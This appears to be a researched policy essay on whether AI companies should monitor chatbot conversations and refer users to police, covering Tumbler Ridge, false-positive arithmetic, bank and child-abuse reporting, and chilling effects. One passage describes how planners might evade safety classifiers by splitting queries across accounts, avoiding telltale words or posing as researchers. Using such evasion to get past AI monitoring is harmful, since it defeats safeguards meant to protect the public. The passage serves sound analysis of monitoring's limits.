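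Debate over the bill has centred on its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate speech, with little attention to its police-reporting provisions. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, told the committee that online hate has real consequences and cited Tumbler Ridge as an example. But the known warning in that case was in a private conversation with a chatbot, and the company had already closed the account in response. A ban on teenagers' social media accounts does not address the failure in handling that warning, whatever the ban's other merits.

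### The province, the families and the critics

British Columbia has argued most strongly for outside control. When the bill appeared, Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said that self-regulation by platforms was not keeping people safe, according to Karadeglija and Lee's *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots* (2026). The premier, David Eby, wanted a national standard for reporting problematic interactions. After the Mother Jones report, Sharma asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, said in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that he thinks existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough.

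The families say OpenAI knew that the shooter had exchanged violent messages with its chatbot and chose not to tell anyone who could have acted. In their lawsuits, they seek to establish that the company had a duty to warn, which OpenAI denies. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), Canadian law already allowed companies to disclose in an emergency but did not require it, so the decision was OpenAI's. The families have a good argument that a private company should not make such decisions under rules that nobody outside it can see.

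Geist, by contrast, would respond to the same secrecy by making companies disclose their policies and then seeing whether those policies need changing. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026), he recalls that in 2021 the government proposed proactive monitoring and rapid reporting to the police, and that critics warned this would lead platforms to over-report lawful speech. A later bill exempted private messages and imposed no general duty to search. Geist, who has likened chatbots to email, thinks chatbot users deserve the same protection.

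Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia who studies internet policy, told BetaKit that laws made in reaction to a horrific crime may fail to prevent similar acts and may create new harms. He also pointed out that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell ChatGPT, including messages from people in mental distress. This is a serious problem with lowering the threshold for reporting users, because if officers cannot sort the reports, a company that refers more people could bury the urgent cases among the rest.

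These positions are partly compatible. Geist's disclosure rules would give the families some of the openness they want, and a referral rule limited to explicit threats would not require the wide monitoring he fears. They still disagree about what should happen when a company's published policy turns out to be poor. Under the current bill, the company could keep that policy until the review.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies and whether those replies could have influenced the shooter's behaviour. In February the office asked OpenAI about its policies and its applications' interactions with the shooter. The company did not comply, so the office opened the investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The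 Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The result could bear on what the model should have done, as well as on whether staff should have called the police.

OpenAI's stance on privacy is awkward because it cited the province's privacy law in California as a reason to keep the chats sealed, while resisting an order from the official who oversees that law. OpenAI may have sound legal objections to the order's scope. But when a user has died and the provider's own conduct is in question, the provider is a poor judge of how much secrecy the user's privacy requires.

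The same commissioner had joined three others in May in finding that OpenAI broke Canadian privacy laws while developing and training its early ChatGPT models. They found that it had gathered vast amounts of personal information without valid consent, including details about health and political views, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. Canadian authorities have faulted OpenAI for collecting too much personal information and for reporting too little to police. These complaints are compatible, because a company could keep less data on everyone and still act on an explicit threat that its reviewers see.

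### What carries over to biological weapons

A referral policy has the best chance of working in cases like Tumbler Ridge. The user reportedly wrote about committing violence, the police knew where she lived, and officers know how to check a home for guns. OpenAI's revised criteria suit this kind of danger because behavioural experts can compare a user with many earlier attackers and judge whether angry talk is turning into a plan.

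Those criteria do little to expose a pathogen project, which might look like months of ordinary laboratory questions. The reviewer would need to be a biologist and to know whether the user had a laboratory, an employer and a legitimate project.

Lowering the threshold for reporting threats to police mostly leads to wrongful reports about people who have written about hurting someone, many of them distressed or joking. A lower threshold for biology would instead affect students and researchers who had asked ordinary questions about their subject, and a police visit could damage their careers. Biological weapons could kill far more people than a shooting, which is a reason to accept more false alarms about them, but specialists would need to check those alarms before police visited anyone.

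Several practical lessons carry over. A company should record when a reviewer recommends a referral and who overrules it, review old bans when its criteria change, and know which official to call. As with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, OpenAI banned the hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025 without reporting them to the authorities. If a report concerned a suspected pathogen project, though, the RCMP's cybercrime centre would presumably have to pass it to people who understand laboratories, and the warning could get lost again.

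## Why searches for very rare offenders produce mostly false alarms

An AI company that refers more suspected weapons makers to the police will also report more innocent people. When real weapons makers are very rare, even an excellent detector flags far more innocent people than guilty ones.

### Working out what a flag is worth

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait in question, before anyone applies a test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom it flags anyway. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the trait, which is what a police officer holding a list of names needs to know. If the base rate is b, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f, then:

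positive predictive value = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack with a biological weapon. A classifier flags 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 planners and about a million innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in 10,000 is a planner. Nobody knows how many planners there really are, but even if there were 1,000, only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be a planner.

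A false-positive rate of 0.1% is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because users send many messages and any of them could be wrongly flagged. If each user sends 1,000 messages a year, the classifier must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless message in a million to keep the share of innocent users flagged that year to 0.1%. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards blocked 4.7% of the harmless requests, though those requests presumably resembled harmful ones more than ordinary questions do.

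Published test results can mislead for the same reason. OpenAI reported that about 35% of the exchanges its slower filter for ChatGPT agent flagged were harmless, but that figure depends on the share of dangerous exchanges in the test. Dangerous exchanges are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so the harmless share of flags is probably much higher there.

### What further stages of review add

Companies do not call the police about everyone a classifier flags. If trained reviewers read all the flagged accounts and keep 95% of the planners and 1% of the innocent people, about 94 planners remain among some 10,000 people, so planners are still under 1% of the group. If specialists then look into each remaining case and keep 90% of the planners and again 1% of the innocent, about 85 planners and 100 innocent people remain.

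| After this stage (invented figures) | Planners left | Innocent people left | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | about 1 billion | 0.00001% |
| Classifier | 99 | about 1 million | 0.01% |
| Human review | 94 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Specialist inquiry | 85 | about 100 | 46% |

Each stage multiplies the odds that a remaining person is a planner. The multiplier is the share of planners the stage keeps, divided by the share of innocent people it keeps. It is 990 for the classifier, 95 for the reviewers and 90 for the specialists, which multiply to about 8.5 million. The odds began at one in ten million, so they end up a little worse than even.

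A large company could afford this work. At ten minutes an account, the review would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 80 people working full time for a year. The company would also need more than 40 specialists if each of their cases took a day. But the reviewers would read the private conversations of a million innocent people to find 94 planners, and six others would already have gone undetected.

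The multiplication works only if the stages make unrelated errors. In practice, the innocent people a classifier flags are mostly virologists, students and novelists whose questions resemble a planner's, and a reviewer who reads the same words will tend to make the same mistake. If the reviewers and the specialists each kept 20% of the innocent people instead of 1%, about 40,000 would remain alongside the 85 planners, so only about one person in 470 would be a planner. A later stage helps most when it uses different information, such as whether a university confirms that the user works in its laboratory.

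Skilled planners who know about the classifier may evade it by avoiding telltale words, spreading their questions over several accounts or posing as vaccine researchers. If these tactics reduced its sensitivity from 99% to 20%, the classifier would flag only 20 of the 100 planners and still flag a million innocent people. Better reviewers could not find the other 80, because they would never see those accounts.

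Sensitivity is also very hard to measure. A company can estimate its false-positive rate by checking a sample of flags from ordinary users, but it would need hundreds of known weapons plotters to confirm that it catches 99% of them. It has to test on invented cases instead, written by people who may not think like an attacker, so it may know very little about how many real plotters it misses.

### The dispute over data mining for terrorists

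Several American agencies faced this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they considered searching large databases for signs of terrorist planning. Jeff Jonas, a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that such searches would not work.

Banks can train software to spot credit-card fraud because they see thousands of known frauds every year. Major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each one differs from the last, so software has no pattern to learn. Searching for unusual behaviour instead would flag innocent people, since everyone is unusual in some way, and could miss a terrorist who tries to act normally.

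Jonas and Harper calculated that a system with 99% accuracy would flag about three million people if it searched 300 million Americans for the 19 hijackers of 2001. Shops tolerate error rates like this because a wasted advertisement costs about a dollar, but a wasted terrorism investigation costs far more and takes agents away from real leads. Jonas and Harper preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections, which they thought could have exposed the plot.

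After the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched his records for people whose characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, he thought might suggest ties to terrorism. He eventually produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them had been hijackers.

That result is better than Jonas and Harper allowed in one respect. One in 240 people on the list was a hijacker, compared with about one in 16 million Americans, and the FBI could have looked into all 1,200 people listed. But Asher made the list after the attacks, when he knew who the hijackers were and how they had worked, so it is weak evidence of what he could have found beforehand. The list also missed 14 of the 19 hijackers, and because he was looking for certain Muslims, the people he wrongly listed belonged to a minority.

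Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, answered them before the Senate Judiciary Committee a month later. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, accepted that a single test for a very rare trait gives mostly false alarms. In Taipale's example, a test with 99.9% accuracy, applied to 300 million people including 3,000 terrorists, produced 299,997 false alarms and 2,997 correct ones. But Taipale called it naive to assume that a real system would run one test and then punish everyone it flagged.

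On this account, a real system starts with a group in which terrorists are more common than usual. It applies a cheap, broad test to the group and a more intrusive one only to the people the first test flags. Analysts then follow the connections of confirmed suspects to find people the earlier tests missed. For example, many innocent people share a frequent-flyer number, but someone who shares one with a known terrorist deserves attention.

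Taipale thought the shortage of past attacks mattered less than it seemed, because analysts can learn the patterns of preparation for an attack, such as identity theft, setting up front businesses and buying weapons. Teams who study terrorists' manuals can act out other preparations. Trying to avoid detection can also give people away. For example, British forces in Northern Ireland watched the side roads near their checkpoints to see who turned off.

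Taipale's main condition was that a flag should lead only to further screening, never to serious consequences by itself. If OpenAI's software wrongly flags a million people and they get only the stricter refusal boundary, some students and researchers lose useful answers. If OpenAI sent police to their homes, the harm would be enormous. How many wrongful police visits people should accept depends on how bad the feared catastrophe is, but they can accept many more errors at a stage that only blocks an answer.

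The staged system has weaknesses, some of which Taipale conceded. Its favourable results came from research models, and Taipale wanted tests in real conditions. The method also depends on connections between people, because Taipale assumed that attacks big enough to threaten national security still needed some organisation. Chatbot accounts reveal much less than telephone or flight records about who knows whom, and a person working alone has no network to find. Many steps before a biological attack, such as buying equipment, happen outside the chat.

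Trying to get around the filters in a chat is the closest equivalent to a driver turning off before a checkpoint. It is a useful signal, but curious people and security researchers do it too.

The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Taipale quoted a blog post in which Jonas said data mining could help officials decide which of several hundred thousand people with expired visas to look at first. In that case officials already have a reason to examine the whole group, and the software only sets the order. Narrowing the group also helps when searching AI users. If a company searched only accounts that had asked about making pathogens more dangerous, and there were a million of these, including 50 of the 100 planners, the same classifier would flag about 50 planners and 1,000 innocent people. Nearly one flag in 20 would be right. But the search would miss the other 50 planners,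 and the false-positive rate would probably be higher among people who ask such questions.

Taipale is right about the arithmetic, since screening in stages and searching narrower groups both change the expected share of false alarms. But Jonas and Harper's point about the lack of examples still holds, because multiplying error rates across stages gives a reliable answer only if someone has measured those rates.

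### What banks' reports to the government yield

Banks and child-protection services have reported suspicions on a huge scale for decades, so their records are evidence of how such searches work in practice. US banks and other financial firms must file suspicious-activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. They filed 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

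FinCEN does not say what share of these reports the police use. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, found that they filed more than 640,000 in 2017 and that about 4% led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Banks dislike the cost of reporting, so they have a reason to make it look wasteful. The figure is also old, and a report can be correct even if nobody follows it up. Still, money laundering is far more common than planning a biological attack, and banks have had decades of examples to learn from.

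Investigators use the reports mostly to look up people they already suspect. In 2025, 88.6% of the criminal cases opened by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) concerned someone a financial firm had already named in a filing, but only 11.7% of its investigations began with a filing. The government's authorised users searched the records more than 63.9 million times that year. This pattern fits Jonas and Harper's preference for starting from a suspect, although some reports do give investigators their first lead.

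The numbers are much smaller for terrorism. FinCEN counted 636 suspicious-activity reports in 2025 that named subjects of the FBI's international terrorism programme, about one in 7,500 of all reports filed. Most reports concern fraud and other crimes, so this ratio is not a failure rate. But it does show how rare terrorism reports are, even in a system that Congress expanded after 2001 partly to catch terrorists.

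Banks' incentives lead them to file more reports about legitimate activity. Thomson Reuters' *Suspicious Activity Reports 2023* (2023) describes "defensive" filing, in which firms report too broadly to protect themselves. Firms face no regulatory risk for filing a poorly supported report, but they can face heavy penalties for failing to report something suspicious. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in 2025.

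The government has begun to admit the problem. IRS investigators want clear explanations from banks, not "defensive volume", according to the legal news service Mondaq. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* describes a Treasury proposal to stop judging banks' money-laundering controls by how much paperwork they produce. But software could easily cancel out any improvement. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to increase filings dramatically, and nobody has settled whether the current filings lead to useful police work.

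### What reports of child abuse images yield

Online services send reports of child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Over 10% of the reports from companies had too little information to show where the offence took place.

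NCMEC says it referred more than 18.8 million reports to the police and classed another 4.5 million as informational, which add up to more than the total it received. A referral means the reporting company supplied enough detail for police to act, so the count does not show how many reports they used. NCMEC identified about 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

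Amazon's reports that year illustrate the base-rate problem. The company scanned billions of items from the public web for known abuse images before using them to train AI models. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley that the scan had found 1,098,047 possible instances and that it reported all of them to NCMEC. People later checked them and found that 4,376 were real and 99.6% were false alarms. Amazon withdrew the false reports.

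Even if Amazon scanned only two billion items, it wrongly flagged less than 0.06% of them, a lower rate than the classifier in the invented example. Nearly all the flags were still wrong because real abuse images made up such a tiny share of what Amazon scanned.

*Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting “CSAM” That Wasn’t*, a 2025 update by the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, notes that Amazon admitted over-reporting to avoid missing anything. A loose filter made sense for deciding what to leave out of the training data, since losing a million harmless pictures matters very little, but Amazon was wrong to use the same filter to decide what to report. For Amazon Photos, which stores customers' own pictures, people verify each match, and the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts.

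Other companies wasted investigators' time in other ways, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC told the senator that TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation. Discord sent chat logs without the participants' locations or account details. Of the Snapchat reports that police gave feedback on, they judged over 80% unusable.

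Some of these reports may have concerned real offenders, but they lacked a name or a place, so officers could not act on them. Such reports take up time much as false ones do, and a report that officers reach too late does not help a child in danger.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

The volume of false alarms burdens investigators, but a single one can badly harm an innocent person. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father who photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021 to track the problem. A nurse then asked the family to send pictures for the doctor. The father's phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software flagged them as abuse.

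Google disabled Mark's account, and he lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, along with his phone number. The police obtained warrants for everything in the account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not tell Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after Mark sent it the police report.

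Google says a person confirms such flags, but human review did not clear Mark. The reviewers saw no rash or redness in the pictures, and did not know at first that he had taken them because his son was ill. Google then searched the rest of his account and found an old video of a child in bed with an unclothed woman, which it also considered a problem. Mark did not remember the video, but thought it was probably a family moment with his wife and son. Searching more of a flagged person's data can therefore make an innocent person look guiltier, because reviewers already suspect something.

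Police in Houston investigated and cleared another father after the same software flagged pictures he had taken for a doctor. NCMEC said it had alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, a count that included both men's sons even though both reports were false alarms. These two cases don't show how common such mistakes are, because Google filed over 600,000 reports that year and few people accused of this crime would want publicity.

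In a Florida case, the accusation led to an arrest. Software matched two pictures in a Verizon customer's cloud storage to NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints. Verizon's contractor reported them automatically, although NCMEC had labelled one of the matches only "unconfirmed". The customer, Lawshe, said that both pictures plainly showed adults and that nobody had looked at them before the report. Prosecutors dropped the charges. He sued Verizon and its contractor, and they settled in January 2026. The court then cancelled an earlier ruling letting part of his case go ahead.

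Requiring a person to look at every flagged picture might have spared Lawshe, but Pfefferkorn doubts it, because it is hard to see why the police arrested him if the pictures so obviously showed adults. She also warns that reviewing every match would overwhelm smaller companies and expose more workers to traumatic images. But she agrees that the incentives are bad, because a company loses nothing by filing a false report, even though the user can lose a job or a family.

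AI companies are acquiring similar incentives. Families are suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge because it did not report a user to the police, while a user it wrongly reports may never learn why the police came. If the families win, OpenAI's safest course will be to refer anyone its reviewers are unsure about.

Outside scrutiny can improve the quality of reports without reducing the pressure to make them. After Grassley wrote to eight companies, NCMEC told him that all eight had significantly improved their reports, according to a later Senate Judiciary Committee statement. This was possible because NCMEC receives all the reports and can compare companies. No single body receives AI companies' referrals about weapons or violence, so nobody can tell a company that most of its referrals are useless.

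## What monitoring does to reading, asking and research

Monitoring can also harm people whom no software ever flags. Someone who knows that a company may read a question and pass it to the police might decide not to ask it. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful reading, speech or research because someone may be watching. It produces no complaint or case file, so it is harder to count than a wrongful police visit.

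### Why a record of reading differs from a record of conduct

Unlike a bank record, which shows that someone made a payment, a record of what they read or asked shows ideas they may have dropped an hour later. Chat logs reveal more than library loans do, because people type half-formed thoughts into chats, argue for positions they don't hold and describe fears they have told nobody else. Anyone who reads the log later has to guess which of these they are looking at.

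Julie Cohen, an American law professor, made the classic argument for protecting readers in *A Right to Read Anonymously* (1996). She was writing about publishers, who were designing software that could record who opened each essay they sold and charge for every reading.

Cohen argued that people form opinions in response to what they read and hear, so if somebody can watch them doing it, they will avoid controversial material and some speech will never happen. Cohen concluded that the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, should protect anonymous reading too. In 1965, the Supreme Court had already struck down a rule that made people notify the post office if they wanted to receive communist propaganda, because having to ask would almost certainly deter them.

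Cohen also thought that what people read is a poor guide to their allegiance. A scholar may study *The Turner Diaries*, a racist novel that has inspired terrorists, while despising the movement behind it. Treating a list of readers as a list of sympathisers is therefore misleading, whereas a membership list at least records accurately who joined.

Neil Richards, another American law professor, broadened the idea in *Intellectual Privacy* (Richards, 2008), which started from freedom of thought and derived protections for private spaces, reading and confidential communication. A conversation with a chatbot can involve all three at once, since people often use it at home, read what it writes and confide in it. In a later book of the same name, Richards (2015) urged people to worry less about tabloid gossip and much more about companies and governments looking into the minds, conversations and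 reading habits of ordinary people.

### Whether asking for instructions is already a step towards an attack

Some laws make speakers identify themselves so that they can answer for any harm they do. Cohen argued that this reason does not apply to readers, because "the mere act of reading cannot injure". This claim is hard to accept for weapons instructions. Because a chatbot can correct a user's mistakes, asking it for a working method looks more like recruiting a helper than borrowing a book. Much of the preparation for a biological attack would also be learning, so investigators who never looked at what people learn might find nothing until a pathogen existed.

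Cohen's article leaves some room for this objection. Cohen accepts that reading a trade secret without permission may cause an injury, and that a sufficiently important government interest may override readers' rights. For the second point, Cohen cites a 1990 ruling that let Ohio punish people for possessing child pornography even at home. Preventing mass death is at least as serious an aim.

The case for monitoring is strongest when a user asks for detailed steps to make or spread a weapon and keeps rephrasing the request after refusals. Hardly anyone needs such instructions for an innocent purpose, apart from a few specialists and the people who test the safeguards. The case is weak when someone asks how a virus spreads or why a past attack failed, because a general answer does little to help anyone carry out an attack.

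Even the most dangerous requests do not necessarily justify monitoring the people who make them. Cohen described the right to read as a right to receive information from a willing speaker, so it does not entitle anyone to information from an unwilling one. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent therefore does not infringe the right, but a company that answers and records who asked might. The Constitution restrains governments rather than private companies, but monitoring by either affects a reader in much the same way. On this view, companies should prefer controls on the model to monitoring wherever either would work. Some virologists would disagree, since they might accept scrutiny in exchange for a useful answer.

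### What people stopped reading after 2013

These arguments assume that people read less when they think someone is watching. Millions of people learned about NSA surveillance at once through Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "nuclear enrichment", on a list the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles received over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Their combined views fell from an average of about 2.78 million a month before the 2013 Snowden leaks to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of about 19%.

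A simple average could hide a decline that had already begun, so Penney also fitted a line that could jump and change direction in June 2013:

views in a month = a + b × (months since the study began) + c × (1 after the leaks, 0 before) + d × (months since the leaks)

Here b is the earlier trend, c is the sudden change in views and d is the change in trend. Penney left out the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic in two of the months. Views of the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month. They dropped by about 694,000, or 24%, at the time of the leaks, and then fell by about 26,000 a month.

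Part of that drop was a general decline, since traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia fell by about 15% in the same month. That leaves roughly ten percentage points that might come from fear of surveillance. Overall traffic soon began growing again, but views of the terrorism articles kept falling. Penney also found almost no change in views of infrastructure articles such as "Bridge" and "Port authority".

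In another comparison, views of a group of articles about domestic security agencies fell by about 19%. Penney describes this drop as statistically insignificant in the text but marks it as significant in the appendix. After a correction for the similarity between consecutive months' traffic, the drop shrank to 7% and was not statistically significant.

Penney acknowledged several limits. The data stop in August 2014, so they do not show whether the effect lasted. They count page views rather than people, and do not show which country readers were in or whether they found the same material elsewhere. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, so public interest in terrorism may have been unusually high that spring and due to fall anyway.

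Traffic to Wikipedia's Hamas article casts some doubt on the idea of a lasting chill. The article had about 72,000 views in a typical month but more than 1.2 million in July 2014, a year after the Snowden leaks. Fear of the NSA did not keep people away when a war made them want to know about a terrorist group. Casual curiosity seems easier to discourage, and Penney worried about losing it because citizens need to understand terrorism to argue about policy.

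In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker collected Google data for 2013 on 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Some terms came from the same government list, some were personally embarrassing, and the rest were among the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 people recruited online each rated one term, and the ratings included how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government.

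Searches for terms rated more likely than average to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the leaks. In the United States, searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend did not fall significantly, which suggests that Americans were reacting to the government in particular. In the other countries, those searches fell too. Marthews and Tucker found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the leaks had happened in June 2012. The original result held when they accounted for the amount of news coverage.

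Their data also have weaknesses. Google publishes an index from 0 to 100 instead of the number of searches, and does not fully explain how it calculates the index. The government's list also included words like "agriculture", and its terms averaged only 1.62 out of 5 for the risk of trouble, so many of the "high-trouble" searches were fairly innocent. If the result is right, this makes it more worrying, because people were avoiding words that hardly anyone would consider suspicious.

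Surveys support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence, since people may misremember or exaggerate what they changed. The Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22% of American adults said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the leaks.

Publicity about surveillance seems to have reduced reading on sensitive subjects by about a tenth, at least for some months. Some of the missing readers could have been would-be terrorists, which would be a benefit, but they can only have accounted for a tiny share of a drop of hundreds of thousands of views a month.

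### Whether chatbot users would react more strongly

Both studies concern an encyclopaedia and a search engine more than a decade ago, and monitoring could affect chatbot users more. People write to a chatbot in full sentences, usually from an account, and they may know that the company reports some users to the police. OpenAI disclosed in 2025, in the middle of a long blog post, that it does this. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected angry reactions, which show that some people cared but not whether they changed what they typed.

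The effect could also be smaller. Chatbots feel private, and many people have grown used to companies collecting their data. Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in 2025 without much apparent fear.

Penney could do his work because Wikipedia's traffic figures are public. AI companies hold the equivalent figures for their own products, and if they ask the public to accept monitoring, they should be willing to find out what it discourages. OpenAI could count questions about lawful but sensitive subjects, such as the history of anthrax, in the weeks before and after its 2025 announcement and around the news coverage of Tumbler Ridge. It could publish the totals without examining any individual, using grouped analysis like that of Anthropic's Clio.

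### The Florida woman who wrote to a "diary"

Some users have already been reported for what they wrote. According to a Florida arrest report, a Claude user who called herself "Carli" wrote on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, a human reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police, according to Business Today. Deputies detained a woman at her home without incident, and as of 30 September she faced a felony charge of making a written threat of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism.

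She described the conversation as a diary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. The article appeared before her arraignment, set for 2 November, and relies mainly on the police's account. Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case, and the court file listed no lawyer for her.

The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, told a local television station that what people share with an AI companion is "never truly anonymous". The case for sending deputies is strong because, if the arrest report is right, the user had named a target and a method and then mentioned a weapon. The deputies could not tell from the text whether she meant it, and if they had waited and she had attacked, people would have asked why they ignored a plain warning. OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter had been in the news all year.

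What someone writes can justify a visit without justifying a felony charge. People have long written in diaries about things they would never do, partly to vent anger. Florida's law applies to a written threat only if another person could see it. If the woman thought that only a machine would read her words, she was not trying to frighten anyone. The sheriff's office learned of the threat only because Anthropic was monitoring the conversation. If a court counts the company's reviewer as that other person, monitoring helps create the offence it detects, because private writing becomes a criminal threat once an employee can read it.

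Prosecutors could answer that Anthropic's privacy policy warns users about disclosure to the police, but few people read such policies. The policy that took effect on 10 September allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". That wording could cover much more than a planned shooting.

Tom's Hardware counted this as at least the third Claude conversation to reach the police since August, and the others ended differently. In San Antonio, police arrested a 22-year-old man over questions about a shooting at a nearby elementary school. In San Francisco, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he had bought a rifle, but was neither arrested nor charged. OpenAI had earlier reported a Florida man who wrote to ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded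 guilty in August to charges including written threats to kill and received eight years' probation.

None of these reports shows how many harmless people receive a visit, because newspapers mostly cover cases that end in an arrest. Anthropic publishes figures on government requests, but those figures exclude the referrals it makes itself.

### The artist with bacteria in his house

The prosecution of Steve Kurtz shows what can happen when officials suspect someone of a much worse crime. Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, made exhibitions about biotechnology with the group Critical Art Ensemble. In May 2004 his wife died of heart failure in her sleep, and he called the emergency services. The police noticed the laboratory equipment and dishes of bacteria he used in his art and called the FBI. Agents detained him, searched the house and took his computers, papers and cultures. He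 was writing a book about germ warfare, so his reading would have looked as alarming as his equipment.

The officers had reason to check. The anthrax letters had killed five people less than three years earlier, and a woman had just died in a house that contained bacterial cultures. But the bacteria were common species that rarely harm healthy people, and tests found no danger to the public.

Prosecutors charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud rather than weapons offences. They brought the same charges against Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh who had helped him obtain the bacteria. The order had cost about $256, and the charges carried up to 20 years in prison. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. A judge dismissed the case against Kurtz in April 2008, almost four years after his wife's death.

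A neighbour with no interest in biology would never have faced a fraud investigation over a $256 order. De Mello Barreto's proposal addresses this problem by letting police use monitoring data only to prevent catastrophic harm. Investigators who searched a chat log for signs of a weapon and found a paperwork offence could not then pursue it. Without such a rule, officials who have spent a lot of money on a false alarm may be tempted to look for another offence to justify the expense.

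Police noticed Kurtz because of objects in his home, and he could show the bacteria to experts who recognised the species. If a company reports someone over a series of questions, that person will have a harder time proving their innocence, because nobody can test whether a question about aerosols came from a novelist's curiosity.

### People who want to talk about violent thoughts

Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they want the thoughts to stop. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, can have unwanted images of hurting someone, which horrify them. Others who describe such thoughts are angry, drunk or psychotic, and a few are dangerous. If people expect to be reported to the police, some of those who most need to talk may say nothing.

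OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might refer threats against other people to the police but was not referring people who talked of harming themselves. Someone who confesses a wish to hurt a relative therefore risks being reported to the police. Several of the critics in Al-Sibai's article feared that armed officers without the right training would make a mental health crisis worse, and Al-Sibai notes that police had killed a man in such a crisis earlier that year. Sam Altman had recently said that conversations with ChatGPT deserved the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor, and the policy is hard to reconcile with that statement.

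The police could also lose some warnings if people stop confiding in chatbots. Suppose 1,000 people with serious violent plans confide in a chatbot and the company refers 10% of them, or 100 people, to the police. If looser criteria raised that share to 15%, but publicity about the referrals led half of the 1,000 to stop confiding, the police would hear about only 75. These figures are invented, and people who stop confiding leave no record from which to estimate the real ones. Not everyone has stopped, since users were still typing threats into Claude in August and September 2026, months after the news from Tumbler Ridge.

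Therapists face a similar problem, and they commonly tell new patients which statements they cannot keep confidential. When a conversation turns to violence, an AI company could likewise say in plain language that it does not report people for having violent thoughts, but that it may report a user who describes a plan against a particular person or place. Some dangerous users would then avoid giving details. But people frightened by their own violent thoughts would know that it was safe to ask for help, and people with no plan are surely the larger group.

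### Who carries the burden

Monitoring rules that apply to every user still affect some people more than others. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens or explosives, and can support monitoring without being burdened by it. The burden falls on people whose work or identity makes their ordinary questions look suspicious.

Monitoring most clearly affects biologists and security researchers, because they need to know how an attack works to defend against it. Identity checks can help some of them but shut others out. Scientists at large companies are better protected, since their employers can often keep the records and review the alerts themselves. A doctoral student with a personal account has no such protection, and a police visit could do more damage so early in a career.

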